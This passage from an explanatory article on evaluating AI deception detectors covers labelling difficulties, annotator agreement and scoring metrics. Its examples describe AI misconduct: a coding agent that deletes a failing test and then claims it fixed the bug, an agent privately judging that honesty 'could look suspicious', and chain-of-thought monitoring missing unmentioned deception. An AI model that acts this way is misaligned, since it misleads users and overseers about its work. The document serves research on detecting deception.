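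An annotator who reads one of these summaries sees a critical description of an applicant that would look the same in either case. To label it, the evaluator would need to run an experiment, such as telling the model that nobody is checking for nationality and seeing whether its summaries change. This is much more expensive than asking another annotator, and the result describes the model's general behaviour, which may not apply to every transcript.

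People can also disagree about role-play. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a thriller-style scene in which the agent snapped to attention and assured the President that everything was safe. MASK's labelling procedure would count this as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. But Gemini may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction, in which case it wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Actors also say things they believe to be false, but under the traditional definition they aren't lying, because they don't intend the audience to believe them.

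Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether MASK prompts could plausibly come from real use. The larger and newer models rated most of them much less plausible than a set of real prompts. When asked to guess the job of the person behind a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed AI safety researcher. These results are suggestive, but the question itself might make a model more likely to doubt a prompt, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini may not have considered whether the scene was real while acting it out.

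One can also doubt whether "only role-playing" means much for a language model. A human actor has a character of their own to return to, and will usually stop acting if someone is in real danger. Training gives a chatbot the character of a helpful assistant, but this may be only the most likely of many characters it can produce. Safety depends on whether the model would drop the deceptive role in a real emergency, and an evaluator can't easily test this without staging an emergency that the model takes to be real.

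The remaining problem is that a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it identified itself as Qwen when asked. They conclude that the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make its answer false but honest. The answer looks like a lie because Gemini gives its real name without those instructions. But telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing rarely made it identify itself correctly after the Qwen prompt, though this nearly always worked after the MASK prompts. Stubborn instruction-following doesn't explain the result either, since instructing Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

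Researchers often infer a model's belief from one conversation and use it to label another. If the model contradicts its earlier answer, they call the new answer a lie. This method fails whenever the new prompt has changed the model's belief.

These cases reflect a general difficulty with attributing beliefs to language models. Smith and colleagues treat a system as believing something to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. This works well for animals because their aims are fairly obvious. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, it presumably thinks there is food there. People are unsure about both the aims and the beliefs of a language model, and in an ordinary conversation all it can do is make more statements. If it makes one claim on Monday and the opposite claim on Tuesday, there may be no independent behaviour to show which it believes.

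### Possible ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find each useful but none sufficient by itself. One is to label knowing falsehoods instead of deception, as Liars' Bench does. The evaluator then doesn't have to establish what the model was trying to achieve, and getting models to say false things is much easier than getting them to deceive strategically. But the evaluator still has to know what the model believes. If researchers train a model to answer wrongly after a certain phrase, it may learn to give an answer it knows is false, or it may learn that the phrase changes which answer is right. Role-play also remains a problem, because it isn't clear whether a line in a story counts as a falsehood.

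Researchers can also take labels from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If the model writes that it plans to mislead the user, few annotators will disagree about the label. However, evaluators who rely on this method will label deception as honest whenever the model doesn't mention it in its reasoning. A detector that only recognises written mentions of deception would then get a perfect score. Smith and colleagues also expected future models to need written reasoning less. By October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues could cite evidence that models were becoming more capable without it, and several cases in which developers had accidentally trained on the reasoning in ways that may make it less reliable.

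A third approach is to train a known belief into a model, for example with invented documents that all treat some claim as true. The researchers still have to check that the training worked, using the same methods they would use for any other belief. Smith and colleagues cite research in which such training sometimes failed, especially when the claim was implausible. Checking is even harder if the researchers also train the model to hide what it believes, because then they can't simply ask it.

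Alternatively, evaluators could study agents doing realistic work. An agent's actions can contradict its words, providing some of the evidence that conversations lack. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports that it fixed the bug, the deletion is evidence about what it knew. But realistic tasks also allow more innocent explanations, and training may have rewarded the agent for sounding convincing without making it intend to deceive. Smith and colleagues think that current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

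Finally, developers could train detectors on simple lies and hope that they also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can check whether they do without reliable examples of strategic deception, though they don't say that the approach will fail. A company would need evidence that a detector works on strategic deception before taking a costly step, such as halting a model's release, in response to its alarm.

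One lie-detection researcher has replied more optimistically. He agrees that the field is difficult and progress has been slow, but thinks a good solution is to label statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. He argues that, for many factual statements, researchers can measure whether a model believes them. He also argues that people should be able to detect when AI systems say things they believe to be false, whatever the systems are trying to achieve.

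*Telling FIBS* takes this approach, and it gives annotators something definite to check. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement:

- The transcript contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the result of a tool call.
- The model contradicts the statement under some pressure or incentive, but affirms it when a minimal change to the prompt removes the pressure.
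- The model learned the statement in training, and could not have done well in training without learning it.

The optimistic reply seems right about refund policies and similar facts, where both the model and the annotator can see the evidence. It is less convincing for a model's identity or goals. Removing the pressure from a prompt might also change the model's belief, as the Qwen instructions apparently did, and the comparison would then show a changed belief rather than a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues also chose not to detect statements that are true but misleading, so Claude Sonnet 5's message about taking the west room would count as honest.

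### How often annotators agree

Human annotators of AI deception agree surprisingly often, given these difficulties. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), annotators inferred an imposter's intentions from the logs of a social game. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), two researchers judged models' responses to software-engineering tasks in scenarios designed to test either active or passive deception.

| Study | Sample | Agreement between people |
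|---|---|---|
| *DECOR*, all responses | 600 responses | kappa 0.84 |
| *DECOR*, education only | 120 responses | kappa 0.55 |
| *Lies We Can See* | 48 game logs | kappa 0.79 |
| *Four Bridges* | 24 runs | alpha 0.71 |
| *SWE-DeceptionBench*, active deception | 50 responses | 92% |
| *SWE-DeceptionBench*, passive deception | 50 responses | 90% |

Most of these samples are small, and the percentages for *SWE-DeceptionBench* aren't comparable with the other figures. If both researchers had labelled half of the responses deceptive, 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84, compared with 0.56 in the earlier example, where each annotator flagged only 10%.

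Agreement also depends on how much of the evidence the annotators can see. In one of *DECOR*'s scenarios, a celebrity's publicist has agreed to invent a health problem to excuse the celebrity's absences, and the prompt asks for a believable tweet. The model writes one that blames exhaustion and dehydration. The annotators can see from the prompt that the excuse is invented, so they can easily agree that the tweet is deceptive. That is enough for *DECOR*, which measures how a response distorts the available facts and deliberately avoids judging intent. But the annotators' agreement doesn't show whether the model was strategically deceiving anyone or only writing what its user had requested.

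### When annotators agree on the wrong label

Artstein and Poesio warned that annotators can agree and all be wrong. When annotators label AI deception, they may all be wrong about what the model believes. Suppose that in 50 of 100 transcripts, a model contradicts what it says in other conversations. It is lying in 40 of these, but in the other 10 the prompt has changed its belief, as may have happened with Gemini and Qwen. The annotators don't know this, so they label all 50 "deceptive" and the other 50 "not deceptive". Their kappa is 1.0, but 10 of their 50 "deceptive" labels are wrong.

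These labels would also give the wrong detector a higher score. A detector that read the model's beliefs perfectly would flag only the 40 real lies, for a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89. One that just looked for contradictions would flag all 50 transcripts and score 1.0 on both. Neither adding annotators nor reporting kappa would reveal the problem. The evaluator would have to test the model's beliefs directly, for instance by checking whether it keeps to its claim when told it can stop role-playing.

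Human speakers can sometimes provide better labels themselves. Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected messages from people playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances and often betray them. Senders marked which of their own messages were lies, and recipients marked which messages they thought were lies. A sender might occasionally mark a message carelessly, but they knew what they believed and what they wanted the recipient to think, while a third person reading the messages later has to guess both.

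Asking a language model is less reliable. Asad and colleagues had models report how likely their own answers were to be true. These reports helped to detect deception, but the researchers caution that they don't directly establish what a model believes. In *Four Bridges*, each agent wrote down private thoughts that the other players couldn't see. In the run where Claude Sonnet 5 wished everyone good luck, it wrote privately that warning the other player "could look suspicious". The note reads like a confession and would persuade most annotators, but the researchers excluded private notes from their classifications. They point out that a model knows this field is being recorded, so an agent that wrote nothing incriminating there might still have been deceiving the others.

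## What the majority label does to the score

A majority label doesn't record how close the vote was. If five annotators vote 3–2 that the opened-package transcript is deceptive, a detector that labels it honest agrees with two of them, but it loses as much credit as it would for disagreeing with all five on another transcript.

Scoring against the majority label can hide a large difference between detectors. For example, suppose five annotators label 1,000 transcripts, agreeing unanimously on 600 and splitting 3–2 on the other 400. Two detectors each get 100 majority labels wrong, so both have an accuracy of 0.90. Detector C makes all its mistakes on contested transcripts, and detector D makes all of its on unanimous ones. C therefore matches 4,100 of the 5,000 annotator votes, while D matches only 3,700.

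### How well another annotator would score

The votes also affect what counts as a good score. On these 1,000 transcripts, a competent human annotator should expect an accuracy of only 0.84. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, explain this with a model. They assume that the test set uses majority labels, that another trained annotator would match the majority label with probability p, and that annotators choose independently. They estimate p from the votes, so p is 0.6 for a 3–2 item and 1.0 for a unanimous one.

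The new annotator's expected accuracy is then p. Expected F1 also depends on the base rate b. Out of N items, the annotator should produce bpN true positives, b(1 − p)N false negatives and (1 − b)(1 − p)N false positives. The two kinds of error add up to (1 − p)N, so N cancels from the F1 formula:

expected F1 = 2bp / (2bp + 1 − p)

An annotator who matches the majority 80% of the time has an expected F1 of 0.80 if half of the items are positive, but only 0.44 if a tenth are. In the second case, 100 items would give 8 true positives, 2 misses and 18 false alarms.

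For a test set with mixed levels of agreement, expected accuracy is the average of p over the items. For the 1,000 transcripts, that is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. F1 depends on where the positive items are. If 100 of the transcripts are deceptive, and they are equally common among the unanimous and the contested ones, expected F1 is 0.51. If 80 of the 100 are contested, it falls to 0.46. Positive items are often the contested ones. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of 24,000 tweets in which 5% were called hate speech by most coders but only 1.3% by all of them.

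### Radiologists and AI models on the same X-rays

Elangovan and colleagues tested their model on 500 chest X-rays from a dataset called CheXpert. Five radiologists had independently labelled each X-ray for a range of findings, and three more provided a human comparison. The researchers then asked Gemini 3 and two other AI models, all since superseded, whether each patient had each condition. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the results were as follows:

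| Vote of the five radiologists | X-rays | Positive | F1, Gemini 3 | F1, radiologists | Accuracy, Gemini 3 | Accuracy, radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 142 | 51% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 4–1 | 196 | 37% | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 5–0 | 162 | 4% | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| All | 500 | 30% | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Using only the votes, the formulas predict that another radiologist would have an accuracy of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.69 on the full set, which is close to the three radiologists' averages of 0.81 and 0.68.

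Over all 500 X-rays, the radiologists' F1 was only 0.02 higher than Gemini 3's, so the model could appear to perform at human level. On the X-rays where the five radiologists agreed, the gap was 0.35. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that contested items can make a weak system look as good as an expert, because nobody can reliably match a label that was nearly random.

The figure of 0.35 exaggerates the difference, however. Only about six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart. Gemini's precision and recall imply that it found four of them, missed two and raised 13 false alarms, while the average radiologist raised about two. Gemini was clearly worse at recognising normal hearts, but with so few positives, 11 extra false alarms produce a large gap in F1. The gap in accuracy was 0.07, only slightly more than the 0.06 on the full set.

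The results for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, are better evidence. The five radiologists agreed on 345 X-rays, nearly half of which showed a device. On these 345, the comparison radiologists had an accuracy of 0.98 and Gemini 3 had 0.72. On the 50 X-rays with a 3–2 vote, the comparison radiologists' accuracy was 0.67 and Gemini's was 0.62, and Gemini's F1 was slightly higher than theirs. Someone who tested only on the contested X-rays would have missed how often Gemini reported devices that weren't there.

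F1 doesn't always show this pattern when accuracy does. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the central part of the chest), Gemini trailed by 0.46 in F1 both where the five radiologists split 3–2 and where they agreed, but its accuracy gap grew from 0.10 to 0.31.

Agreement among raters also affects the scores of language models used as judges. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people rate each of thousands of chatbot replies. A judge matched the most common label on 93% of the replies where all five people agreed, 80% where three or four did, and 75.5% where only two did.

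### Reporting scores by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever the overall score is below about 80%. The report should also give the number of items and the base rate at each level, and the number of annotators per item. This is good advice, but the 80% cut-off is only a rule of thumb. Calling every transcript in detector A's test set honest gave an accuracy of 0.90, so a useless detector can score above the cut-off. An evaluator who has the individual votes might as well report results by agreement level whatever the overall score.

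Scores on small groups of items can be misleading. An annotator who matches the majority 60% of the time has a 17% chance of scoring at least 80% on ten items, but only about one chance in 60,000 on a hundred. In CheXpert, only ten X-rays had a 3–2 vote on whether the patient had a fracture. The comparison radiologists averaged 0.80 on these, well above the expected 0.60, but with so few X-rays this is probably weak evidence of their skill with difficult fractures.

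The people a classifier is compared with must also not have helped set the labels. Elangovan and colleagues reanalysed about 200,000 German mammograms but had no separate doctor to compare with the AI system, so they simulated one by picking at random from the votes behind each label. Where the original doctors had agreed, any vote picked would match the label, so the simulated doctor was bound to score 1.00. The AI system's F1 on those mammograms was 0.11, but the gap of 0.89 doesn't measure how far it was behind a real doctor.

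### Where the assumptions fail

The formula for expected F1 assumes that annotators match the majority equally often on positive and negative items, but that isn't true in CheXpert. On X-rays with a 3–2 vote, the comparison radiologists should have matched 60% of the positive labels and 60% of the negative ones. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum, they matched 43% of the positive labels and about 82% of the negative ones. For atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), they matched 76% of the positive labels and about 44% of the negative ones. They seem to have used a stricter standard than the original five radiologists for enlarged cardiomediastinum and a looser one for atelectasis.

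These differences mostly cancel out in accuracy, which was 0.66 and 0.60, but they affect F1 more. The formula predicts an F1 of 0.56 for the cardiomediastinum and 0.60 for atelectasis, while the radiologists averaged 0.51 and 0.66. An evaluator who knows that annotators lean one way should estimate p separately for positive and negative items.

Five votes also give only a rough estimate of p. If 90% of all radiologists would call an X-ray positive, a panel of five has a 59% chance of being unanimous, but the next radiologist still has a 10% chance of disagreeing. This helps explain why the comparison radiologists averaged 0.95 rather than 1.00 on unanimous X-rays. When an item divides people evenly, five votes can't split more evenly than 3–2, so the estimate of p is at least 0.6 even though the true figure is 0.5.

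It is harder to check whether annotators make errors independently. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) had ten experts choose between pairs of structures and counted a choice as an error if it went against a computed score. If two experts each err on 20% of comparisons, and their errors are independent, they should disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of them. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than their error rates predicted under independence.

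This could mean that the experts shared a criterion that the score lacked. It could also mean that some comparisons were hard for everyone, so the study then compares experts only on comparisons of similar difficulty. Elangovan and colleagues' model allows for varying difficulty, because p can differ from item to item. It is more vulnerable to a habit that annotators share. If all five annotators mistake a changed belief for a lie, p will be 1.0, and a new annotator who labels the transcript correctly will be marked wrong.

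### Scoring against each annotator's stable label

An evaluator can avoid the majority label by comparing the detector with every vote. However, some votes are slips, and a detector shouldn't lose credit for failing to reproduce them. Gordon and colleagues try to remove the slips while keeping the real differences of opinion. Their method, the disagreement deconvolution, estimates each person's stable label, meaning the answer they would give most often if they labelled the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. For a yes-or-no question, it works like this:

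1. Measure how often annotators contradict themselves. If someone departs from their stable label with probability q, two of their answers to the same item will differ with probability r = 2q(1 − q). Solving for q gives q = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
2. Correct the votes. If a share s of the votes say "toxic", the share of annotators whose stable label is "toxic" is (s − q) / (1 − 2q), with negative results set to zero.
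3. Draw about ten labels for each item from the corrected shares, and compare the detector's one prediction with each of them. Any ordinary score, such as accuracy or AUROC, can then use these comparisons.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to Jigsaw, a set of 1.8 million online comments, each rated for toxicity by four to ten annotators. In about 100,000 cases, an annotator labelled the same comment again. Among comments with votes near 60–40, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a q of 0.176. After correction, a 6–4 vote for "toxic" becomes a split of about 65–35. If q were larger than the minority's share of the votes, the correction would leave only the majority label.

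The researchers then scored an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label. Its AUROC is 1.0 by the usual method but 0.73 against the stable labels. Its recall against the stable labels is only 0.49, so about half of the stable "toxic" labels belonged to comments that most annotators had called harmless. Scores fell much less on tasks with less room for opinion. The same kind of classifier was still 91% accurate at recognising objects in photographs and 99.7% accurate at choosing the meaning of a word in a sentence.

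A detector with graded scores could have an AUROC above 0.73, although Gordon and colleagues describe the imaginary classifier's scores as the highest that any classifier could reach. That classifier only outputs yes or no, so it gives the same score to a comment that nobody finds toxic and one that 40% of people do. A detector with graded scores could rank the second comment higher.

The correction is also approximate. When the researchers estimated q from patterns of agreement between annotators, as they must for datasets without repeated labels, the AUROC was 0.81 instead of 0.73. They also tested the method on 577 comments that at least one annotator had labelled three or more times, taking each person's most frequent answer as their stable label. The correction closed only about 36% of the gap in AUROC between the raw votes and the stable labels. Also, someone who changes their mind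 about a comment might accept either decision, but the method counts only one as correct.

The researchers also tested a real toxicity classifier, whose AUROC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. It was a recurrent neural network, a design older than today's language models, so we can infer little about current detectors from its score. Newer models haven't changed the imaginary classifier's score, which depends only on the annotators' votes.

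Later work has shown how uncertain such estimates can be. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, applied deconvolution to texts that an average of 3.4 annotators had labelled for emotion. Inoshita treats scoring against a random annotator, the majority label and the label distribution (using "soft metrics") as separate tasks, because the best possible score is different for each.

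Inoshita estimated how much of a classifier's error would be unavoidable for any classifier when scored against a random annotator. The estimates ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the statistical method. A figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible one, so at least some of these estimates must be too high. All of Inoshita's checks supported only the claim that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable. With three or four votes per item, an evaluator can show that disagreement limits the score, but can't determine the limit precisely.

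### Does human agreement cap a classifier's score?

*Why2Speak* (2026) sorts contributions to a discussion into types such as factual correction. Excluding items marked "none", its classifier agreed with one annotator at a kappa of 0.46, while the two annotators agreed with each other at 0.23. These results seem to conflict with the paper's claim that an automatic labeller can't exceed the reliability of its labelling scheme. They also seem to conflict with what researchers often claim, that a classifier can't agree with people more than people agree with one another.

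Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested the claim with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, with some randomness, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple classifier learned from the training labels. Over 100 runs, the classifier's F1 against the annotators averaged 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other averaged 0.58.

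A classifier can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other because it is consistent. Suppose each annotator independently calls a certain kind of item positive 70% of the time. Two annotators will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of these items, while a classifier that always says "positive" will agree with each annotator on 70%. The classifier also has an advantage when one annotator is consistently stricter than the other. It learns a standard between theirs, so it disagrees with each of them less than they disagree with each other.

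Richie and colleagues then varied the annotators' noise and bias, the classifier's noise, and the importance of a clue that only the annotators could see. The classifier came out ahead in 46 of 54 combinations. It lost only when it lacked the clue, and in most of those cases its outputs were also noisy. This matters for detecting deception because annotators may use evidence that a detector doesn't receive, such as a tool result or the company's refund policy.

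The dispute becomes clearer if we separate the comparisons that people have in mind. Suppose that the votes on the 1,000 transcripts exactly match the views of a larger population of annotators, and that the label is that population's majority:

| Comparison | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| One annotator against another | 0.81 |
| One annotator against the majority label | 0.84 |
| Best possible detector against individual annotators | 0.84 |
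| Best possible detector against the majority label | 1.00 |

The best detector always predicts the majority label, whether it is scored against that label or against individual annotators. A detector with an accuracy of 0.84 against the majority label has matched a typical annotator and can still improve, but 0.84 is the highest possible accuracy against individual annotators, because any answer to a contested transcript will contradict at least 40% of them.

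In practice, a detector can't score 1.00 against the majority label if the label comes from a small panel. When 60% of the population would call a transcript deceptive, a new panel of five has a 32% chance of producing the opposite majority. Even a detector that always predicted the population's majority view would match only 87% of a new panel's labels. A score well above that would suggest that the detector got lucky or had learned the habits of the particular people on the panel.

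Elangovan and colleagues reply to Richie and colleagues that a model can beat humans by chance when agreement is low. With 100 items and a p of 0.6, they calculate a 97% chance of a score between 50% and 70%, so a ten-point lead in one test means little. The warning is fair for single tests, but it doesn't explain an average lead over 100 simulated runs. Their claim that absolute scores stay low where agreement is low is better supported. Richie and colleagues also found that runs with higher agreement between annotators tended to have higher classifier scores.

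Real systems have beaten human agreement too. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found 20 such systems, including one that detects deception in recordings of trials. *Discrepancy Ratio* (Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues, 2020) compares models' disagreement with annotators to the annotators' disagreement with one another. On two medical imaging tasks, its models did better than the best human experts in the data. In *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026), a classifier's agreement with humans approached or exceeded the humans' agreement with one another on several of the qualities it assessed. A detector that has reached the level of human agreement may therefore still be able to improve.

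### Better detectors can make more mistakes on contested items

A detector can score better against the majority label and still become less reliable on contested items. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) studied videos of gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon should have a clear view of certain structures before clipping anything. Three experts judged whether each video showed that view. If only one expert approved, the majority label was normally "insufficient", the same as if none had. Xiang and colleagues call the videos with one approving vote "disputed".

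They set their detector's threshold so that it would wrongly approve about 10% of insufficient videos. In the test, it wrongly approved 8 of the 39 disputed videos (21%) and 17 of the 199 that no expert had approved (9%). The overall rate was 10.5%, close to the target, so a report that gave only this figure would have hidden the difference.

Xiang and colleagues prove that this is expected if each panel is a random sample from a larger pool of experts. A video with one approving vote probably has more support in the pool than one with none. A detector with access to the pool's views would rank videos by their support, so most of its false approvals would be of disputed videos. Among all detectors with the same overall rate of false approvals, the one that correctly approves the most videos also wrongly approves the most disputed ones.

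There is weaker evidence that real detectors follow this pattern as they improve. Across 11 detectors in development, the more accurate ones tended to approve more disputed videos, but the confidence interval for the correlation included zero. In the final test of two detectors, the less accurate one wrongly approved 12 disputed videos and the more accurate one wrongly approved 8. The theorem about increasing accuracy applies to detectors that differ only in how noisily they recover the experts' views, and real detectors differ in other ways.

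Some of these false approvals may not be mistakes. Xiang and colleagues estimate that most experts in the pool would reject 77% of the disputed videos. For the other 23%, the panel's majority may not represent the pool. Without the assumptions behind the 77% estimate, the votes are compatible with any figure from 38% to 100%. The researchers still count every false approval as an error because the check is meant to catch videos that an independent panel would reject.

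A stricter threshold limits false approvals among disputed videos as well as overall. It cut the number from 8 to 2, but the detector then approved only 10% of the sufficient videos in time, down from 35%.

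## Scoring against all annotators instead of the majority

An evaluator who has kept every annotator's vote can score a detector against all the votes without first reducing them to one label. Three kinds of score do this, and each measures something different.

| Question | Score | What the detector has to output |
|---|---|---|
| Does the detector predict how the votes divide? | Manhattan distance, soft accuracy, Jensen–Shannon divergence | A probability for each item |
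| Does it predict what each annotator will say? | Per-annotator error rate | A label for each annotator |
| Are its mistakes on clear items or contested ones? | Normalized excess cost | Yes or no for each item |

### Predicting how the votes divide

Suppose again that five annotators vote 3–2 that the opened-package transcript is deceptive, so the label distribution is 60% deceptive and 40% honest. A detector gives the transcript a probability of 0.9 of being deceptive and 0.1 of being honest. Write P for the share of annotators who chose a label and Q for the probability that the detector gives it. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences:

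Manhattan distance = sum of |P − Q| = |0.6 − 0.9| + |0.4 − 0.1| = 0.6

A perfect match gives 0 and the worst mismatch gives 2. Soft accuracy adds up the overlap instead:

soft accuracy = sum of min(P, Q) = min(0.6, 0.9) + min(0.4, 0.1) = 0.7

Soft accuracy and Manhattan distance are both averaged over the items in a test set. Kurniawan and colleagues took soft accuracy from research on satellite images, where one patch of ground may contain both land and water and so have no single correct label. They interpret a value of 0.7 as getting 70% of the annotators' judgements right. Soft accuracy equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance, so the two scores rank detectors in the same order. If the annotators agree on every item and the detector outputs only 0 or 1, soft accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy.

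The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD = ½ × sum of P log₂(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q log₂(Q/M)

JSD runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Researchers often report 1 − JSD, so that higher is better. The table shows this Jensen–Shannon score for three detectors on the same 3–2 transcript.

| Probability of "deceptive" | Decision at a threshold of 0.5 | Matches the majority? | Soft accuracy | Jensen–Shannon score |
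|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Deceptive | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | Deceptive | Yes | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | Honest | No | 0.70 | 0.93 |

The last detector calls the transcript honest, against the majority, and still has a Jensen–Shannon score of 0.93. Kurniawan and colleagues prove that this score can never be lower than soft accuracy. They start from a 1991 result that limits how far two distributions with a given divergence can overlap:

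sum of min(P/2, Q/2) ≤ (1 − JSD)/2

Doubling both sides shows that soft accuracy is at most 1 − JSD for each item, and therefore on average. They warn that a wrong prediction can score misleadingly close to the maximum of 1.

The effect on a whole test set can be large. Annotators were unanimous on 600 of the 1,000 transcripts from the previous section and split 3–2 on the other 400. A useless detector that outputs 0.5 for every transcript gets a soft accuracy of 0.66 and a Jensen–Shannon score of 0.81 on this set. A real detector's score on either measure doesn't mean much unless the evaluator also reports what a useless detector would get.

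The table also shows a problem with soft accuracy. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.3 get the same score because they are equally far from 0.6, but they lead to opposite decisions. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, object that soft scores measure how well a model's probabilities match people's judgements, not how good its decisions are. This objection is serious if a company will only use the detector's yes or no, but weaker if different users will set different thresholds. A team that reviews transcripts by hand might want to see any transcript that at least 40% of people would call deceptive, which requires accurate predictions of vote shares.

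Deception poses another problem, because the share of annotators who call a response a lie isn't the probability that the model lied. Only one of the two look-alike denials in *Telling FIBS* is a lie. If annotators split evenly on both, a detector that outputs 0.5 for each has perfect soft accuracy, even though its scores don't distinguish the lie from the honest denial.

### How well the distribution scores hold up

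Kurniawan and colleagues tested these scores on six datasets, covering hate speech, offensive tweets, misogyny in Arabic, moral sentiment, legal problems and inference between sentences. The datasets had between about three and 100 annotators per item on average. They trained language models in 14 ways and scored the results against both the majority label and the vote shares.

Two simple training methods did best. One treats every annotator's label as a separate training example, and the other trains the model to predict the share of annotators who chose each label. Each beat training on majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and score. Most of the exceptions involved accuracy or F1 against the majority label, so someone who looked only at those scores would have seen less benefit from keeping all the annotators' labels.

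These results can't show which score is best, since that depends on what people want from a classifier. Kurniawan and colleagues therefore asked 18 practising lawyers to compare classifiers on requests for legal help. Each lawyer read a request, chose the areas of law that applied, and then saw the probabilities from two classifiers. The lawyer could prefer one, both or neither. About 1,200 such comparisons gave the researchers a human rating for each of 13 training methods, which they correlated with the automatic scores:

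| Score | Correlation, RoBERTa | Correlation, LLaMA 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft micro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Micro-F1 against the majority | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon score | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Soft micro-F1 extends soft accuracy to items that can have several labels at once, as a dispute over a rented flat might. Entropy measures how evenly the votes on an item are spread, from zero when they are unanimous to its highest value when they are evenly split. Entropy correlation measures whether the model is unsure about the same items that annotators disagree on.

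The study gives only modest support for soft scores. For RoBERTa, the smaller model, soft micro-F1 did not do meaningfully better than ordinary micro-F1. For LLaMA 3, the two F1 scores against majority labels had almost no relation to the lawyers' preferences, but none of the soft scores had a statistically significant relation to them either. The study covers only 13 training methods per model and one private dataset, which is too little evidence for firm conclusions. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting both soft micro-F1 and the Jensen–Shannon score, and relying on soft micro-F1 when readers need an interpretable figure. On the legal data, a RoBERTa model trained on majority labels had a soft micro-F1 of 0.65 but a Jensen–Shannon score of 0.985, which could be mistaken for near-perfect performance.

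### Predicting each annotator's vote

A detector can predict a 3–2 split perfectly and still be wrong about which annotators are on which side. This matters when annotators use different definitions of deception. A company that has chosen one definition wants to know how well the detector performs under it, and an average over all annotators won't show this.

The organisers of the Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, public contests for systems that learn from conflicting labels, have used a per-annotator error rate. The system predicts a label for each annotator who saw an item. For each item,

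error rate = wrong predictions / number of annotators

and the final score is the average over all items. Suppose annotators 1, 2 and 3 call the transcript deceptive and annotators 4 and 5 call it honest. If a detector predicts that 3, 4 and 5 will say "deceptive" and 1 and 2 will say "honest", its predicted vote shares are exactly right and its Manhattan distance is 0. But it is right only about annotator 3, so its error rate is 80%.

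A detector that gives the same answer for every annotator can also be scored this way, but its error rate on the 1,000 transcripts can't be lower than 16%, because its accuracy against individual annotators is at most 0.84. A detector that learns each annotator's habits could have a lower error rate.

Per-annotator scoring is only possible if the test set records who gave each label. ChaosNLI, the inference dataset that Kurniawan and colleagues used, has 100 labels per item but no annotator identities. Even when identities are recorded, a classifier needs enough labels from each person to learn that person's standard, and it can't learn the standard of someone who joins after training. Some systems model groups of annotators instead. In a 2023 contest on detecting sexism, one team trained separate models for annotators of different ages and genders. This needs less data per person, but people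 of the same age and gender can disagree too.

The error rate counts an annotator's slips the same as their considered opinions, a problem that disagreement deconvolution is meant to avoid. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, propose a score that measures whether a model's errors fall on votes that were unusual for the annotator who cast them. Their task is to find enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. For example, someone who tweets that they won't get a COVID vaccine because they want to have babies is assuming that the vaccine causes infertility. Five annotators judged each of 1,482 tweets. If an annotator who hardly ever finds an enthymeme reports one, failing to predict that vote is a more understandable mistake than failing to predict the annotator's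 usual answer.

### Making clear mistakes cost more

Many detectors only output yes or no, and many users only want to know how bad the mistakes are. Kang and Mussmann give each item a cost that depends on how one-sided the vote was:

cost of a mistake = |log((yes + 1) / (no + 1))|

"Yes" and "no" are the numbers of votes for each label. Adding 1 to both keeps the cost finite when the vote is unanimous. An evenly split item has zero cost because both answers are equally defensible. The normalized excess cost is the total cost of the detector's mistakes divided by the total cost of getting every item wrong. If all items had the same cost, this would be the ordinary error rate.

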